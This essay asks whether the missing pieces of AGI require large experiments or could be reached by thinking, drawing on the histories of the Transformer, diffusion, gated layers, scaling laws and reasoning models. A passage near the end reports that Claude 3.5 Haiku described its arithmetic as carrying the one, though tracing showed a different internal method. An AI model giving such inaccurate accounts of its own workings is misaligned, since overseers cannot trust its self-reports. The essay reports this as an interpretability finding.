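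They explained, reasonably, that the unweighted objective puts less emphasis on removing tiny amounts of noise and more on the harder steps, but it took an experiment to show how much this mattered. Their network also used parts that were not available in 2015, including the Transformer's way of encoding position, which they used to tell the network how far the noising had gone. By the next year, diffusion had overtaken GANs, the leading rival method (*Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, 2021).

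Theory also led to a way of tuning large networks with less compute. The learning rate strongly affects the result, but testing each value takes a training run. Tuning a small network and copying the setting to a large one would take far less compute, but this fails under the standard setup because the best learning rate changes with size. In one simple network in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten as the layers grew from 256 units to 8,192.

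The solution came from asking what happens as a network becomes infinitely wide. When you add up n random numbers that average zero, the typical size of the total grows in proportion to √n. Dividing the total by √n therefore keeps it in a stable range, while dividing by n shrinks it toward zero. A layer of a network adds up many numbers in a similar way. The theory therefore gives rules for how each layer's starting values and learning rate should change with width, so that every layer keeps learning at a steady pace.

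With these rules, the best learning rate for a narrow network is also close to the best for a wide one. The team tuned a model with 40 million parameters and copied its settings to one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the pretraining. This was the first major practical result from a series of theoretical papers.

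The theory explains less than its users thought. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that in realistic language-model training the theory's assumptions hold only briefly at the start. After that, weight decay, a routine technique that shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, keeps learning steady across widths. Kosson and colleagues could largely replace the theory's rules with a different warm-up schedule, which raises the learning rate gradually at the start. The first proof that the best learning rate carries over between widths came only in 2025, in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, and it covers only linear networks, which are much simpler than a Transformer.

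### Trial and error

The Transformer's inventors had good reasons for its main idea and found many of the details by trial and error. Most of the parts already existed. Researchers had often added attention to recurrent networks, and some had used self-attention, in which the tokens of a passage attend to one another, for tasks such as reading comprehension and summarisation. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed the bold step of removing the recurrent part completely.

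*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) gave two main reasons for replacing recurrence with self-attention. First, self-attention can process the tokens in a passage in parallel, which recurrent networks cannot do. Second, it links any two tokens in a single step. In a recurrent network, a signal between distant tokens must pass through every token in between, which makes the connection hard to learn, a difficulty Hochreiter had analysed.

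These arguments did not determine how to build the network. According to the paper's note on contributions, Niki Parmar designed and tested "countless model variants". The paper reports some of them, scored by BLEU, which measures how closely a machine translation matches human ones. The standard version, which ran eight copies of attention side by side, scored 25.8. The score fell to 24.9 with one copy and 25.4 with 32. Using learned values instead of a formula to encode each token's position made almost no difference. Removing dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, lowered the score to 24.6.

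Even when "Attention Is All You Need" gives a mathematical reason for a detail, the reason is sometimes a guess. Vaswani and colleagues divided the attention scores by the square root of the vectors' dimension because they suspected that large scores would leave the model almost no signal to learn from.

The Transformer's inventors understood part of what they had made. They expected it to train quickly, which it did, and they planned to try it on images, audio and video. But they were working mainly on translation, and they did not measure how its advantage over recurrent networks changes with scale. Most of the Transformer's value later turned out to come from that change.

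Theory played an even smaller part in a change to the Transformer's other layers. The plain layers between a Transformer's attention layers multiply each token's numbers by a matrix, apply an activation function, and multiply by a second matrix. A gated layer computes two sets of numbers from the same input and multiplies them together, so that one set controls how much of the other gets through. Other researchers had proposed gated linear units in 2016. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried five versions in a Transformer, making the layers a third narrower to keep the parameters and compute the same.

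All five gated layers did better than the three ordinary ones, with losses of 1.633 to 1.663 compared with 1.677 to 1.683. This included a gated layer without any activation function. Shazeer, who had also helped to invent the Transformer, offered no explanation and credited the success to "divine benevolence". One of the two best versions, SwiGLU, later became a standard part of open language models.

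Six years later, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* that the reasons were still unclear, and proposed one. A network fits some patterns in its training data much faster than others. The condition number measures this imbalance, and the number of training steps needed grows roughly in proportion to it. For a simple two-layer network, Lyu and colleagues calculated that gating reduces the condition number from the order of n/d to n/d², where n is the number of examples and d is the size of each input.

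In their experiments, which included GPT-2, gating mainly sped up training and barely changed the gap between performance on training data and on new data. This fits the calculation, but the calculation assumes random inputs and a simplified account of how networks learn, so it may only partly explain gating's effect in a large Transformer. Developers had used gated layers successfully for years without an explanation for why they worked.

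### The compute behind 36 innovations

A few well-known inventions may not be typical. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) takes a more systematic approach by listing 36 pretraining innovations that went into Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they were built on. It includes an innovation only if one of these models used it, regardless of how often other papers cited it.

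For each innovation, Barnett went back to the original paper, estimated the compute for every model trained in it, including those in side experiments, and added up the results. Some figures came directly from the papers' authors. Barnett also recorded the speed of the hardware where possible, because some ideas need many chips for only a short time. The following examples show the range:

| Innovation | Year | Compute (FLOP) |
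|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (a way to split words into tokens) | 2015 | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| SwiGLU (gated layers) | 2020 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ |
| DeepSeekMoE (a mixture-of-experts design) | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ |

The Transformer's experiments were small even for their time. Vaswani and colleagues used one machine with eight chips, which could have done all 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in Barnett's total for the paper's experiments in about six days. They estimated that training several copies of an earlier recurrent system, combined for English-to-French translation, had taken 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, over 25 times Barnett's total. One modern H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed could repeat the Transformer experiments in little more than a day.

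Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible amount of compute. Most of these divide a training run among many chips without changing the result of the calculation, so a short test is enough. Some still required a lot of hardware. One used the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations could have been developed under a limit on compute. About half used no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and about half could have been developed with no more than eight H100 chips. All but one used less compute than it took to train GPT-3. The exception, multi-token prediction (training a model to predict several tokens ahead), used less than a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

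The figure of one half supports premise 3 less strongly once the innovations are separated by type. Thirteen of the 36 only make the same mathematics run more efficiently, so engineers can judge them mainly by understanding the hardware. The other 23 change what the network computes or how it learns, which is closer to what a missing piece of AGI would have to do. Only eight of those 23, including the Transformer and SwiGLU, used less than 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly GPT-2's level. Most of the rest used more.

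The experiments have also been growing. Barnett estimates that the compute they used rose about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding innovations that used negligible compute. That is much faster than chips became cheaper. If the trend continued, the median innovation in 2028 would take about 10²⁴ FLOP. The growth could mean that new ideas are harder to test, or just that laboratories with more chips run larger experiments. Frontier training runs have grown faster still, about fivefold a year, so a typical experiment has become smaller relative to them.

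### Failures, closed laboratories and unequal innovations

Barnett's totals include only the experiments described in the papers, so they leave out failures and early attempts. The Transformer team's "countless" variants probably took far more compute than the handful in the paper. The totals are therefore a lower bound on the compute the inventors used, but Barnett points out that they may have needed less. The FlashAttention paper took about 15 times as much compute as the Transformer paper, mostly to demonstrate a speed-up that the analysis of memory traffic already predicted. A team short of chips could have made a convincing case with much less compute.

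The totals also leave out the earlier research that an innovation built on and the later work that validated it. Vaswani and colleagues used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to find that the Transformer was good at translation. The evidence that very large Transformers could do much more came from later runs that used far more compute, such as GPT-3. Whether discovering the Transformer took little compute therefore depends on whether discovery means having a working version or knowing how useful it is.

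The list covers only published work, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not reveal everything that goes into their models. Their private discoveries may have taken larger experiments. The list also covers only pretraining, so it omits the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Developers tend to cite their own work, which could make the list less representative. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3.

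Finally, every innovation counts equally, so a small improvement in how a program uses its chips has the same weight as the Transformer. Weighting by importance would probably make past discoveries look cheaper, because the Transformer was one of the least expensive innovations and accounts for most of the measured efficiency gain up to 2023. But that result would depend heavily on one invention, and nobody has comparable estimates for all the newer innovations.

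### Ideas that waited for evidence

None of these inventions was too strange for people to think of, and several were in print for years before anyone showed what they could do. Shazeer tested gated units in a Transformer four years after they were published, and diffusion models first produced good images five years after the idea was published. In both cases the difficulty was recognising which of the available ideas was valuable and finding the version that worked.

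Theory alone was seldom enough to show that a method would work. Dao and colleagues came closest to that, because they could prove that their method gave the same output with less memory traffic. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber derived the core of the LSTM but needed experiments to show that a network could learn with it. The physics behind diffusion led to a method but not to the best training objective, and Shazeer had no theory. For inventions that change how a network learns, a mix of partial reasons and repeated trials is probably more typical than a full derivation.

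Premise 3 is therefore right that thought alone has rarely settled the matter, but wrong about the past if it means that people could not have had the ideas. The experiments they needed were also usually small compared with the largest training runs of their time. This fits the recognition reading of premise 4, on which researchers run experiments to learn which ideas to keep, but gives little support to the claim that they must wait for bigger data centres. However, the history is unavoidably biased because it includes only pieces that someone thought of, so it counts against premise 3 only to the extent that the missing pieces resemble those already found.

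## When does a discovery need large experiments?

The LSTM, the Transformer and diffusion models all required experimental evidence as well as ideas, but the experiments were small compared with the largest training runs of their time. Whether small experiments will also be enough to find the missing pieces of AGI depends partly on what counts as a discovery, because having an idea, noticing that it works and confirming that it works at full scale take very different amounts of compute.

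Coming up with an idea takes no compute directly, though the results of an earlier large run may prompt it. Noticing that it works takes a run big enough for its advantage to stand out from the random differences between runs. A toy network is enough for some ideas, while others have no advantage until the network is large. Confirming that an idea works at full size takes a large run, but developers who trust their smaller tests can build the idea into the next model they were already going to train. This risks wasting that run but avoids an extra one.

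Premise 4 is therefore strongest for ideas that nobody can notice at a small scale.

### Two methods whose curves cross

An invented example shows how a small test can mislead. Suppose everyone uses method A and someone proposes method B. Their reducible loss, the part of the loss above the floor E, depends on training compute C as follows:

A: 10 × C^(−0.05)

B: 30 × C^(−0.075)

B starts out worse but improves faster. The two are equal when C^0.025 = 3, which gives C = 3⁴⁰, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

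| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss, A | Reducible loss, B | B's loss compared with A's | Compute-equivalent gain of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.585 | 1.893 | 19% higher | 0.03 |
| 10¹⁷ | 1.413 | 1.593 | 13% higher | 0.09 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.259 | 1.340 | 6% higher | 0.29 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.122 | 1.128 | 0.5% higher | 0.9 |
| 10²¹ | 0.891 | 0.798 | 10% lower | 9 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.562 | 0.400 | 29% lower | 907 |

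A researcher who compares the methods once, at 10¹⁸ FLOP, sees B lose by 6% and will probably drop it. At 10²⁵ FLOP, B would have matched the other method run with about 900 times as much compute.

But the researcher could run several small tests instead of one. B's deficit shrinks from 19% at 10¹⁶ FLOP to 13% at 10¹⁷ and 6% at 10¹⁸, and extending that trend correctly predicts where B overtakes the other method. Training models with both methods at all three sizes takes 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about an hour and a half on one H100 chip at 40% of its peak speed.

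Real measurements are noisier. Suppose the researcher has only the runs at 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the measured ratio between the two losses is off by up to 1% at each size. The predicted crossing could then fall anywhere from 2.6 × 10¹⁸ to 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Even if the researcher knows A's curve exactly, the predicted gain at 10²⁵ could be anywhere from 31-fold to about 27,000-fold. But B overtakes A in all of these predictions, so the researcher would have good reason to test B at a larger scale long before knowing the size of the gain.

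The example makes small runs look more useful than they would be in practice, for two reasons. Researchers measure the total loss, so they have to estimate E before they can compare the loss above it, and the two fits of the Chinchilla formula gave values of E that differ by more than 0.1. The example also assumes that each method follows a single trend over nine orders of magnitude. If B's curve bent at 10²¹ FLOP, no run at 10¹⁷ would reveal it.

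### How well small runs predict large ones

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) uses the term "proxy model" for a model trained with the same recipe as a large one but orders of magnitude less compute. It cites one case in which a developer accurately predicted a 67-billion-parameter model's performance from proxies that used a thousandth of the compute.

That developer was predicting the effect of scaling up, which is easier than predicting which of two recipes will win. According to several studies cited in the paper, scaling laws for network size and data hold only while the mix of training data stays the same. Abilities that appear suddenly at larger sizes also make prediction harder. The paper argues that researchers can't establish the reliability of proxies using proxies alone, so somebody has to check the predictions with larger experiments. *Small-Scale Experiments*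 cites a survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when built from small models.

A better choice of measurement can help small experiments predict the results of large ones. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) looks for the score on a small model, with perhaps 1 billion parameters, that best tracks the score that matters on a large one, with perhaps 32 billion. Developers could then compare training datasets, or decide whether to train on 3.5 trillion tokens instead of 3 trillion, before training the large model. Accuracy is often a poor choice because a small model that fails every hard problem scores zero, even if a change to its training has raised the probability it gives to a correct solution.

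Anthropic's Science of Scaling team does this kind of work. In Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, its leader, Ted Moskovitz, describes experiments meant to reduce uncertainty for the people who decide on big training runs, before they commit the compute. He says that controlled experiments are hard because so many things vary at once, and stresses the importance of "knowing what an experiment tells you and what it doesn't tell you".

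### The scaling-law error of 2020

Small experiments misled the field at least once. The scaling law that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the network about 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice for two years, building models such as Gopher.

Anyone dividing a budget between two things can ask whether the division is right, but the error in the rule was harder to notice. The old and new rules perform about equally well somewhere around 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ FLOP, so a direct comparison at that size would have shown almost no difference.

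DeepMind's researchers found the error by training over 400 models, which Barnett estimates took 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about 2,600 times as much compute as the experiments in the Transformer paper used, and a third of what GPT-3's training used. The estimate must leave out Chinchilla, the run that confirmed the new rule at full size, because that run alone took more than five times as much compute.

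It is less clear whether the correction needed this much compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that Pearce and Song (2024) traced discrepancies between the major scaling-law studies to small-scale experiments. The 2020 team had not counted the parameters that turn tokens into numbers. These make up a much larger share of a small network than of a large one, so omitting them distorted the trend. A more careful analysis of small runs might have caught much of the error, although that is easier to say in hindsight.

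### Why reasoning models had to wait

The reinforcement learning behind reasoning models had a different problem. It barely works until the model it starts from is good enough.

Reasoning models combine older ideas. Researchers have known for decades how to train a program to repeat actions that earn rewards. In 2022, a team at Google showed that language models solved more maths problems if the prompt included examples with written-out steps. The benefit appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more, and smaller models tended to write fluent steps that made no sense. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek published a recipe for its own in January 2025. By August 2025, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* listed a finding that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer, at least on some benchmarks.

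The need for a good starting model follows from the training method, because a group of attempts that all fail teaches the model nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in a group of 16 is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

When p is 10%, 81% of groups contain a success. At 1% the figure is 15%, and at one in 10,000 it is 0.16%. At one in a million, only about one group in 62,500 contains a success to learn from. Someone who tried the method on a model that weak would have concluded that it failed, even though the same method works on a stronger model. DeepSeek's starting model already solved about 16% of the problems on a US mathematics competition, and reinforcement learning raised that to over 70%.

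Forethought reports that, in several studies, small models did not learn a wide enough range of behaviours and levelled off far below larger ones. It calls this suggestive but not conclusive, and says a clean test would be hard to design because reinforcement learning comes at the end of a long process, so every earlier choice about data and pretraining can affect the result. Reinforcement learning also probably matters most for unfamiliar problems, and researchers have no agreed way to measure how well a model handles those.

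Small models can benefit from reinforcement learning if the problems are easy enough for them, so the method doesn't require a network of any fixed size. The chess models that Shen and colleagues trained had at most a billion parameters, and reinforcement learning still raised the probability of correct moves that had started out unlikely. A researcher with a few chips could have noticed this effect on easy puzzles years earlier, but could not have shown that it would transform results in competition maths.

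That demonstration needed an expensive model, which developers had already trained for other reasons. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning added little to the compute used for pretraining. Once a company publishes a strong model's parameters, outsiders can try such ideas on it without paying for pretraining. Scale made an old method useful here, but finding it did not require a search through large experiments.

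### Do larger budgets make good ideas easier to notice?

Forethought argues that growing budgets generally make scale-dependent ideas easier to notice. If an improvement's compute-equivalent gain grows with scale, a larger experiment shows a larger advantage, whereas an improvement with the same gain at every scale becomes no easier to recognise. A new method has to beat an old one that others have spent years tuning, and a large advantage can let it win even when the first implementation is poor. Researchers would then need less "research taste", the ability to tell promising ideas from poor ones.

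Forethought imagines a world where nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026. In that world, a well-built Transformer might be 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM, and a badly built one might still be 100 times as efficient. Researchers would be unlikely to overlook even the smaller gain.

Method B behaves the same way. Suppose its first version wastes 90% of its compute. At 10²⁰ FLOP, a well-built B would be almost three times as efficient as A, but this version is only about one-eleventh as efficient as A. It doesn't overtake A until 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. At 10²⁵ FLOP it is 29 times as efficient as A, so recognising that it works doesn't take good judgement.

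Forethought also suggests that each increase in compute may open up a new pool of ideas that had no value before. Researchers with 10³² FLOP might find algorithms that were out of reach at 10²⁷. This would strongly support premise 4, but Forethought calls the matter uncertain, and the evidence is mostly analogy. For example, the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do many calculations that no other primate can.

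A good idea is easier to recognise in a larger experiment, but one run at 10²⁵ FLOP uses as much compute as ten million runs at 10¹⁸. A laboratory that tests only at the larger size can try very few ideas, so it needs good judgement to choose them.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) makes the stronger claim that the largest past advances "couldn't just be scaled up from smaller versions" and took large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the total efficiency gain to advances that depend on compute, such as the Transformer, mixture-of-experts networks and multi-query attention, which saves memory.

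However, researchers first found all three in tiny experiments of around 10¹⁹ FLOP. In December 2026, Our World in Data used Epoch AI's database to estimate that training GPT-6 Astra took a record of about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost 100 million times as much. An advantage that grows with scale can still be visible in small experiments. The Transformer never had method B's problem, because it was already ahead of the LSTM in the smallest runs that Gundlach and colleagues compared.

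Multi-query attention is an even weaker example. As a Transformer generates text, it stores numbers for every earlier token, with a separate set for each of the copies of attention that run in parallel. Multi-query attention makes the copies share one set. In a network with GPT-3's dimensions (96 layers, each with 96 copies), this cuts the storage from about 4.7 megabytes per token to 49 kilobytes. Josephson's team saw no training benefit in a small model and classed the method as dependent on compute. But its purpose is to save memory when the model runs, and anyone can calculate that saving for a network of any size, so the experiment only has to show that quality doesn't suffer.

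The team's tests give limited support for the classification. The team used a network of 165 million parameters, measured only pretraining loss, and did not include a full mixture-of-experts network. Josephson acknowledges that the classification rests on these results and a reading of the literature, and that it was not tested at several scales.

The three inventions may also be unusually easy cases, since large advances are easiest to notice early. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei as saying that AI companies regularly find gains of about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold and occasionally tenfold. On method A's curve, a 1.2-fold gain lowers the reducible loss by less than 1%, which random variation between small runs could easily hide. Refined versions of the early inventions have also taken more compute. Barnett gives a figure of 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP for a later DeepSeek method that also saves attention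 memory.

Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could improve itself, disputed Josephson's claim, arguing that researchers might extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson called this a fair point but replied that "small" experiments have grown. Leading laboratories now run them on dozens or hundreds of H100s, which independent researchers can rarely afford.

### What laboratories spend on experiments

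Companies do spend most of their research compute on something other than the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three developers:

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
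| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The total for OpenAI comes from press reports of documents the company showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the end of the year. Epoch AI added $3 billion for training to an estimated $2 billion for research, then estimated the cost of each final training run. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $400 million, most of the roughly $500 million that Epoch AI attributes to all of OpenAI's final runs.

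MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final training runs from each released model's training compute, the speed of the chips, how fully the company used them, and the hourly price. Final runs made up a higher share of R&D compute spending at MiniMax, but much of that share comes from a single video model whose training compute is very uncertain. Without that model's family, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

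The remaining 77% to 90% of the spending went to experiments, synthetic data, and models that the companies never released. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments may account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

Spending has grown rapidly since. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, less than a third of which went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (Josh You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

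These figures show that experiments take a lot of compute in total, but not that any single experiment has to be large. A company could spend billions of dollars on thousands of modest tests. More data centres would then still speed up its research, as mesaoptimizer's argument requires, but an outsider with one very good idea might need only a few such tests. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) treats research labour and compute as inputs that each limit the value of the other, which allows for researchers to save some compute by choosing better experiments.

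The spending also doesn't prove that the companies needed all of it. Denain and Wu expected followers to need fewer experiments, because they can learn what works from the leaders. Followers could then put a larger share of their compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle whether the pattern holds.

In published research, the cost of the experiments behind a typical innovation has roughly doubled every year. The compute behind each innovation in Barnett's list rose 2.53-fold a year, while the computing speed that a dollar buys rose only about 1.3-fold. The speed of the hardware that researchers used rose 2.14-fold a year. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Few university groups could afford that, but it is only 1% to 2.5% of the number of chips that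 Epoch AI assumes OpenAI used to train GPT-4.5 in 2024.

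## Could the missing pieces be too alien to think of?

Past innovations all began with somebody's idea, but mesaoptimizer expects the missing pieces of AGI to be "too alien" for most researchers to reach by thinking. The comment doesn't define "alien", which could mean at least three things.

### Three meanings of "alien"

A missing piece is distant if it depends on concepts many steps away from any that people have now. It may still be small enough that someone who had those concepts could explain it in a few paragraphs, as a programmer today can explain methods that would have meant nothing to Isaac Newton.

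A piece is too complicated if it has more interacting parts than a person can hold in mind, however good the explanation. Mathematics already has results whose proofs are this complicated. In 2016 three computer scientists proved that you can colour the whole numbers up to 7,824 red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all share a colour, but that you can't once you add 7,825. The question and answer are easy to understand, but the proof takes up 200 terabytes, which is too long for anyone to read. Vice's *200 terabyte proof demonstrates the potential of brute force math* reports two of the three making the case for such methods, which check possibilities by computer instead of looking for an elegant shortcut.

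A piece is unpromising if people can think of it and write it down but can't see any sign of its value until they try it at large scale. Reinforcement learning on hard maths problems was like this for years, because weak models almost never produced a correct answer to learn from.

If the missing pieces are distant, premise 3 holds for most researchers, though perhaps not all, since people have come up with distant concepts before. But distance also weakens premise 4 on the recognition reading. Researchers choose experiments to test ideas they already have, and a result that depends on an unknown concept can look like noise.

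If the missing pieces are too complicated to think of, premise 3 holds for even the most gifted theorist. Training could still produce them, as the growth reading of premise 4 allows.

If the pieces are merely unpromising, premise 3 is false as mesaoptimizer worded it, because researchers can stumble upon them by thinking, but can't tell them apart from other ideas that look equally weak. This is the mildest meaning of "alien" and has the most historical support, including gated layers and diffusion. It also gives the clearest reason to run large experiments.

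### The alien computer

mesaoptimizer's phrase links to a 2024 dialogue by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who also wrote the essay that describes the "conceptual AGI" view. Its two speakers, Red and Blue, disagree about how to understand minds. Blue would study the brain, starting with the signals that scientists can measure and working up. Red thinks this would succeed only in the very long run. Someone could simulate the physics of a calculator well enough to predict what it does without understanding addition.

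Red then describes a friend, Green, who has a computer running a program that uses a hash table. Green has never heard of hash tables or anything like them. Green can't use the screen or keyboard, and can only watch the contents of the computer's memory change.

A hash table stores things so that a program can find them quickly. A formula turns each name into a slot number. If the formula turns "Ada" into 417, the program puts Ada's phone number in slot 417, and later finds it by running the formula again instead of searching the whole list. Sometimes two names get the same slot, so the program needs a rule for collisions. The idea is easy to explain, but the table looks like a scatter of values in memory. It may be in a different place each time the program starts. In some programming languages the formula also changes between runs, so even the same data makes a different pattern.

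Blue suggests that Green look for correlations in the memory and infer hidden causes, or simulate known algorithms and compare the patterns. Green could also try combining familiar ideas, ask other people, practise on easier mysteries, develop related mathematics and hope for a connection, or take performance-enhancing drugs. Red accepts that some of this might help, but asking other people is useless if nobody on Earth has the concept, which Red believes is true of minds. And if Green keeps only the ideas that soon improve predictions of the memory, Green may discard the first steps towards the right one.

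Red imagines an alien computer that uses a data structure unknown to humanity, so nobody else can explain it. Red then gives Blue a hint that nobody ever works out what the computer is doing, but in the year 3000 people will call its algorithm "J-trees". The name seems useless until Blue realises that people must eventually invent the algorithm themselves. Red asks why they would invent it, and the likely reason is that J-trees are useful to people who work with computers. The way to understand the alien machine is therefore to program an ordinary computer to do something difficult and valuable.

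Similar advice for Green could be to run a slow calculation on a long list with many duplicates, where it helps to check quickly whether an item has come up before. Anyone who tries to do this well is on the way to inventing the hash table. The real invention happened in roughly this way. Hans Peter Luhn described the method at IBM in 1953 while working on how machines could look things up, which required computers to exist but didn't require a large experiment.

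Benson-Tilsen recommends studying minds by thinking as well as possible, observing that thinking, and changing it to see what happens. He compares this to learning what a car part does by replacing it with another.

### Opposite conclusions from the same difficulty

Benson-Tilsen reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from mesaoptimizer. Both think the important concepts are far from anything researchers now have, but mesaoptimizer infers that finding them will take compute-intensive experiments, while Benson-Tilsen infers that people should construct them through demanding work and reflection. A reader of mesaoptimizer's comment pointed out this tension, and another reader replied that brute force would take the place of thinking.

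The dialogue gives that reply some support. Blue points out that Green could run an automated search, such as gradient descent, and get a program that does the difficult task and has a hash table inside it, while still not knowing what a hash table is. Red concedes this but also wants Green to understand the program. Red's tests of understanding include rebuilding the thing from scratch, using the idea elsewhere, and explaining it to someone else in a few paragraphs. A company that wants AGI might be satisfied with a working program. The dialogue is therefore a problem for the recognition reading of premise 4, but not for the growth reading.

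A reader of the dialogue also objected that hash formulas scramble data on purpose, which makes the example unusually hard. Benson-Tilsen replied that someone who knew what to look for could still recognize the hash table from the memory, and that an algorithm that scrambles data less would illustrate the same point.

Another reader answered that quantum mechanics is just as alien, and that physicists worked it out mostly by patching theories to fit measurements. Between 1900 and 1925 they assembled rules for how atoms behave that everyone admitted didn't make sense, and Werner Heisenberg's quantum mechanics grew out of that work. Physics may be a favourable case, because data is plentiful and theories are easy to check, but research on neural networks arguably has both advantages too.

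Benson-Tilsen accepts that data can be useful. In the comments he wrote that a study of how people parse sentences, for example, might be among the best ways to understand minds within 300 years, but not within 30. His main complaint about ordinary science is that it is too slow, and a company with enough chips to run thousands of experiments at once might not accept his estimate of how long it would take.

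### Learning algorithms are short, learned algorithms are not

A missing piece could be a learning algorithm, which people write, or a learned algorithm, which training produces. Learning algorithms have been short so far. The equations for a Transformer, its loss and its optimiser fit on a page. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, which can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, has about 600 lines of code, although it relies on standard software for the arithmetic. Learned algorithms are far longer. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would fill 350 million pages if printed 500 to a page.

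The difference comes from how much there is to know. Tyres usually look black, for example, but not when they are muddy. A program in which people had typed every such fact and exception would be too long for anyone to understand. A learning algorithm can be short because it learns them from data. The next learning algorithm will probably do the same, so it may also be short.

A short algorithm is easy to hold in mind but can still be hard to find. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible programs of 1,000 bits, the length of about 125 characters of text. The right one may be far from current ideas or look unpromising. Byrnes believes that a simple and powerful algorithm remains to be found. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that taking it from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent might need as little as 0 to 30 person-years of research.

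mesaoptimizer's argument is stronger if the missing piece is a learned algorithm, because such a piece can be as intricate as the network that contains it. For example, training might produce a better way of making and using notes, which could help close the gap in learning after release. But then premise 3 loses most of its importance, since it hardly matters whether people could have thought of something that training would have supplied anyway.

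### Addition by trigonometry

Researchers can test how strange learned algorithms are by studying the inner workings of trained networks, a field called mechanistic interpretability. In one of the field's best-known results, from 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small Transformer did addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. On this clock, 100 + 20 is 7. They trained the network on about 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It memorised those first, and could do the rest only much later.

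A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was too large. The network treated the numbers as angles. It turned a and b into the sines and cosines of wa and wb, where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and combined them using a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

It then scored each possible answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c))

For the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, which corresponds to a whole number of turns, so the score is 1, the maximum. If k is 1, the answers on either side score 0.998, which is too close to 1 to reliably tell them from the right answer. The network therefore added up the scores for five values of k, since a wrong answer that scores high for one will score low for others.

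Nobody programmed this method, and few people would have guessed it. Yet it is neither distant nor too complicated. Turning a hand around a dial is a natural way to picture clock addition, and the trigonometry is centuries old. But Nanda's team could recognise the method because they already knew the mathematics. If the network had used a concept that nobody has, they would have been in Green's position and might have had no result to publish. The successes of interpretability are therefore a biased sample.

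Full-sized language models can be odder. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some components estimated the total while others computed its last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

### Learning from the prompt

The algorithm that lets a language model learn from examples in its prompt is probably the most important learned algorithm so far. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-3 solved about 34% of three-digit additions when the prompt contained only the question, about 65% with one worked example, and about 80% with a larger set. Its parameters didn't change during these tests, so the network must have contained a procedure for learning that nobody had written.

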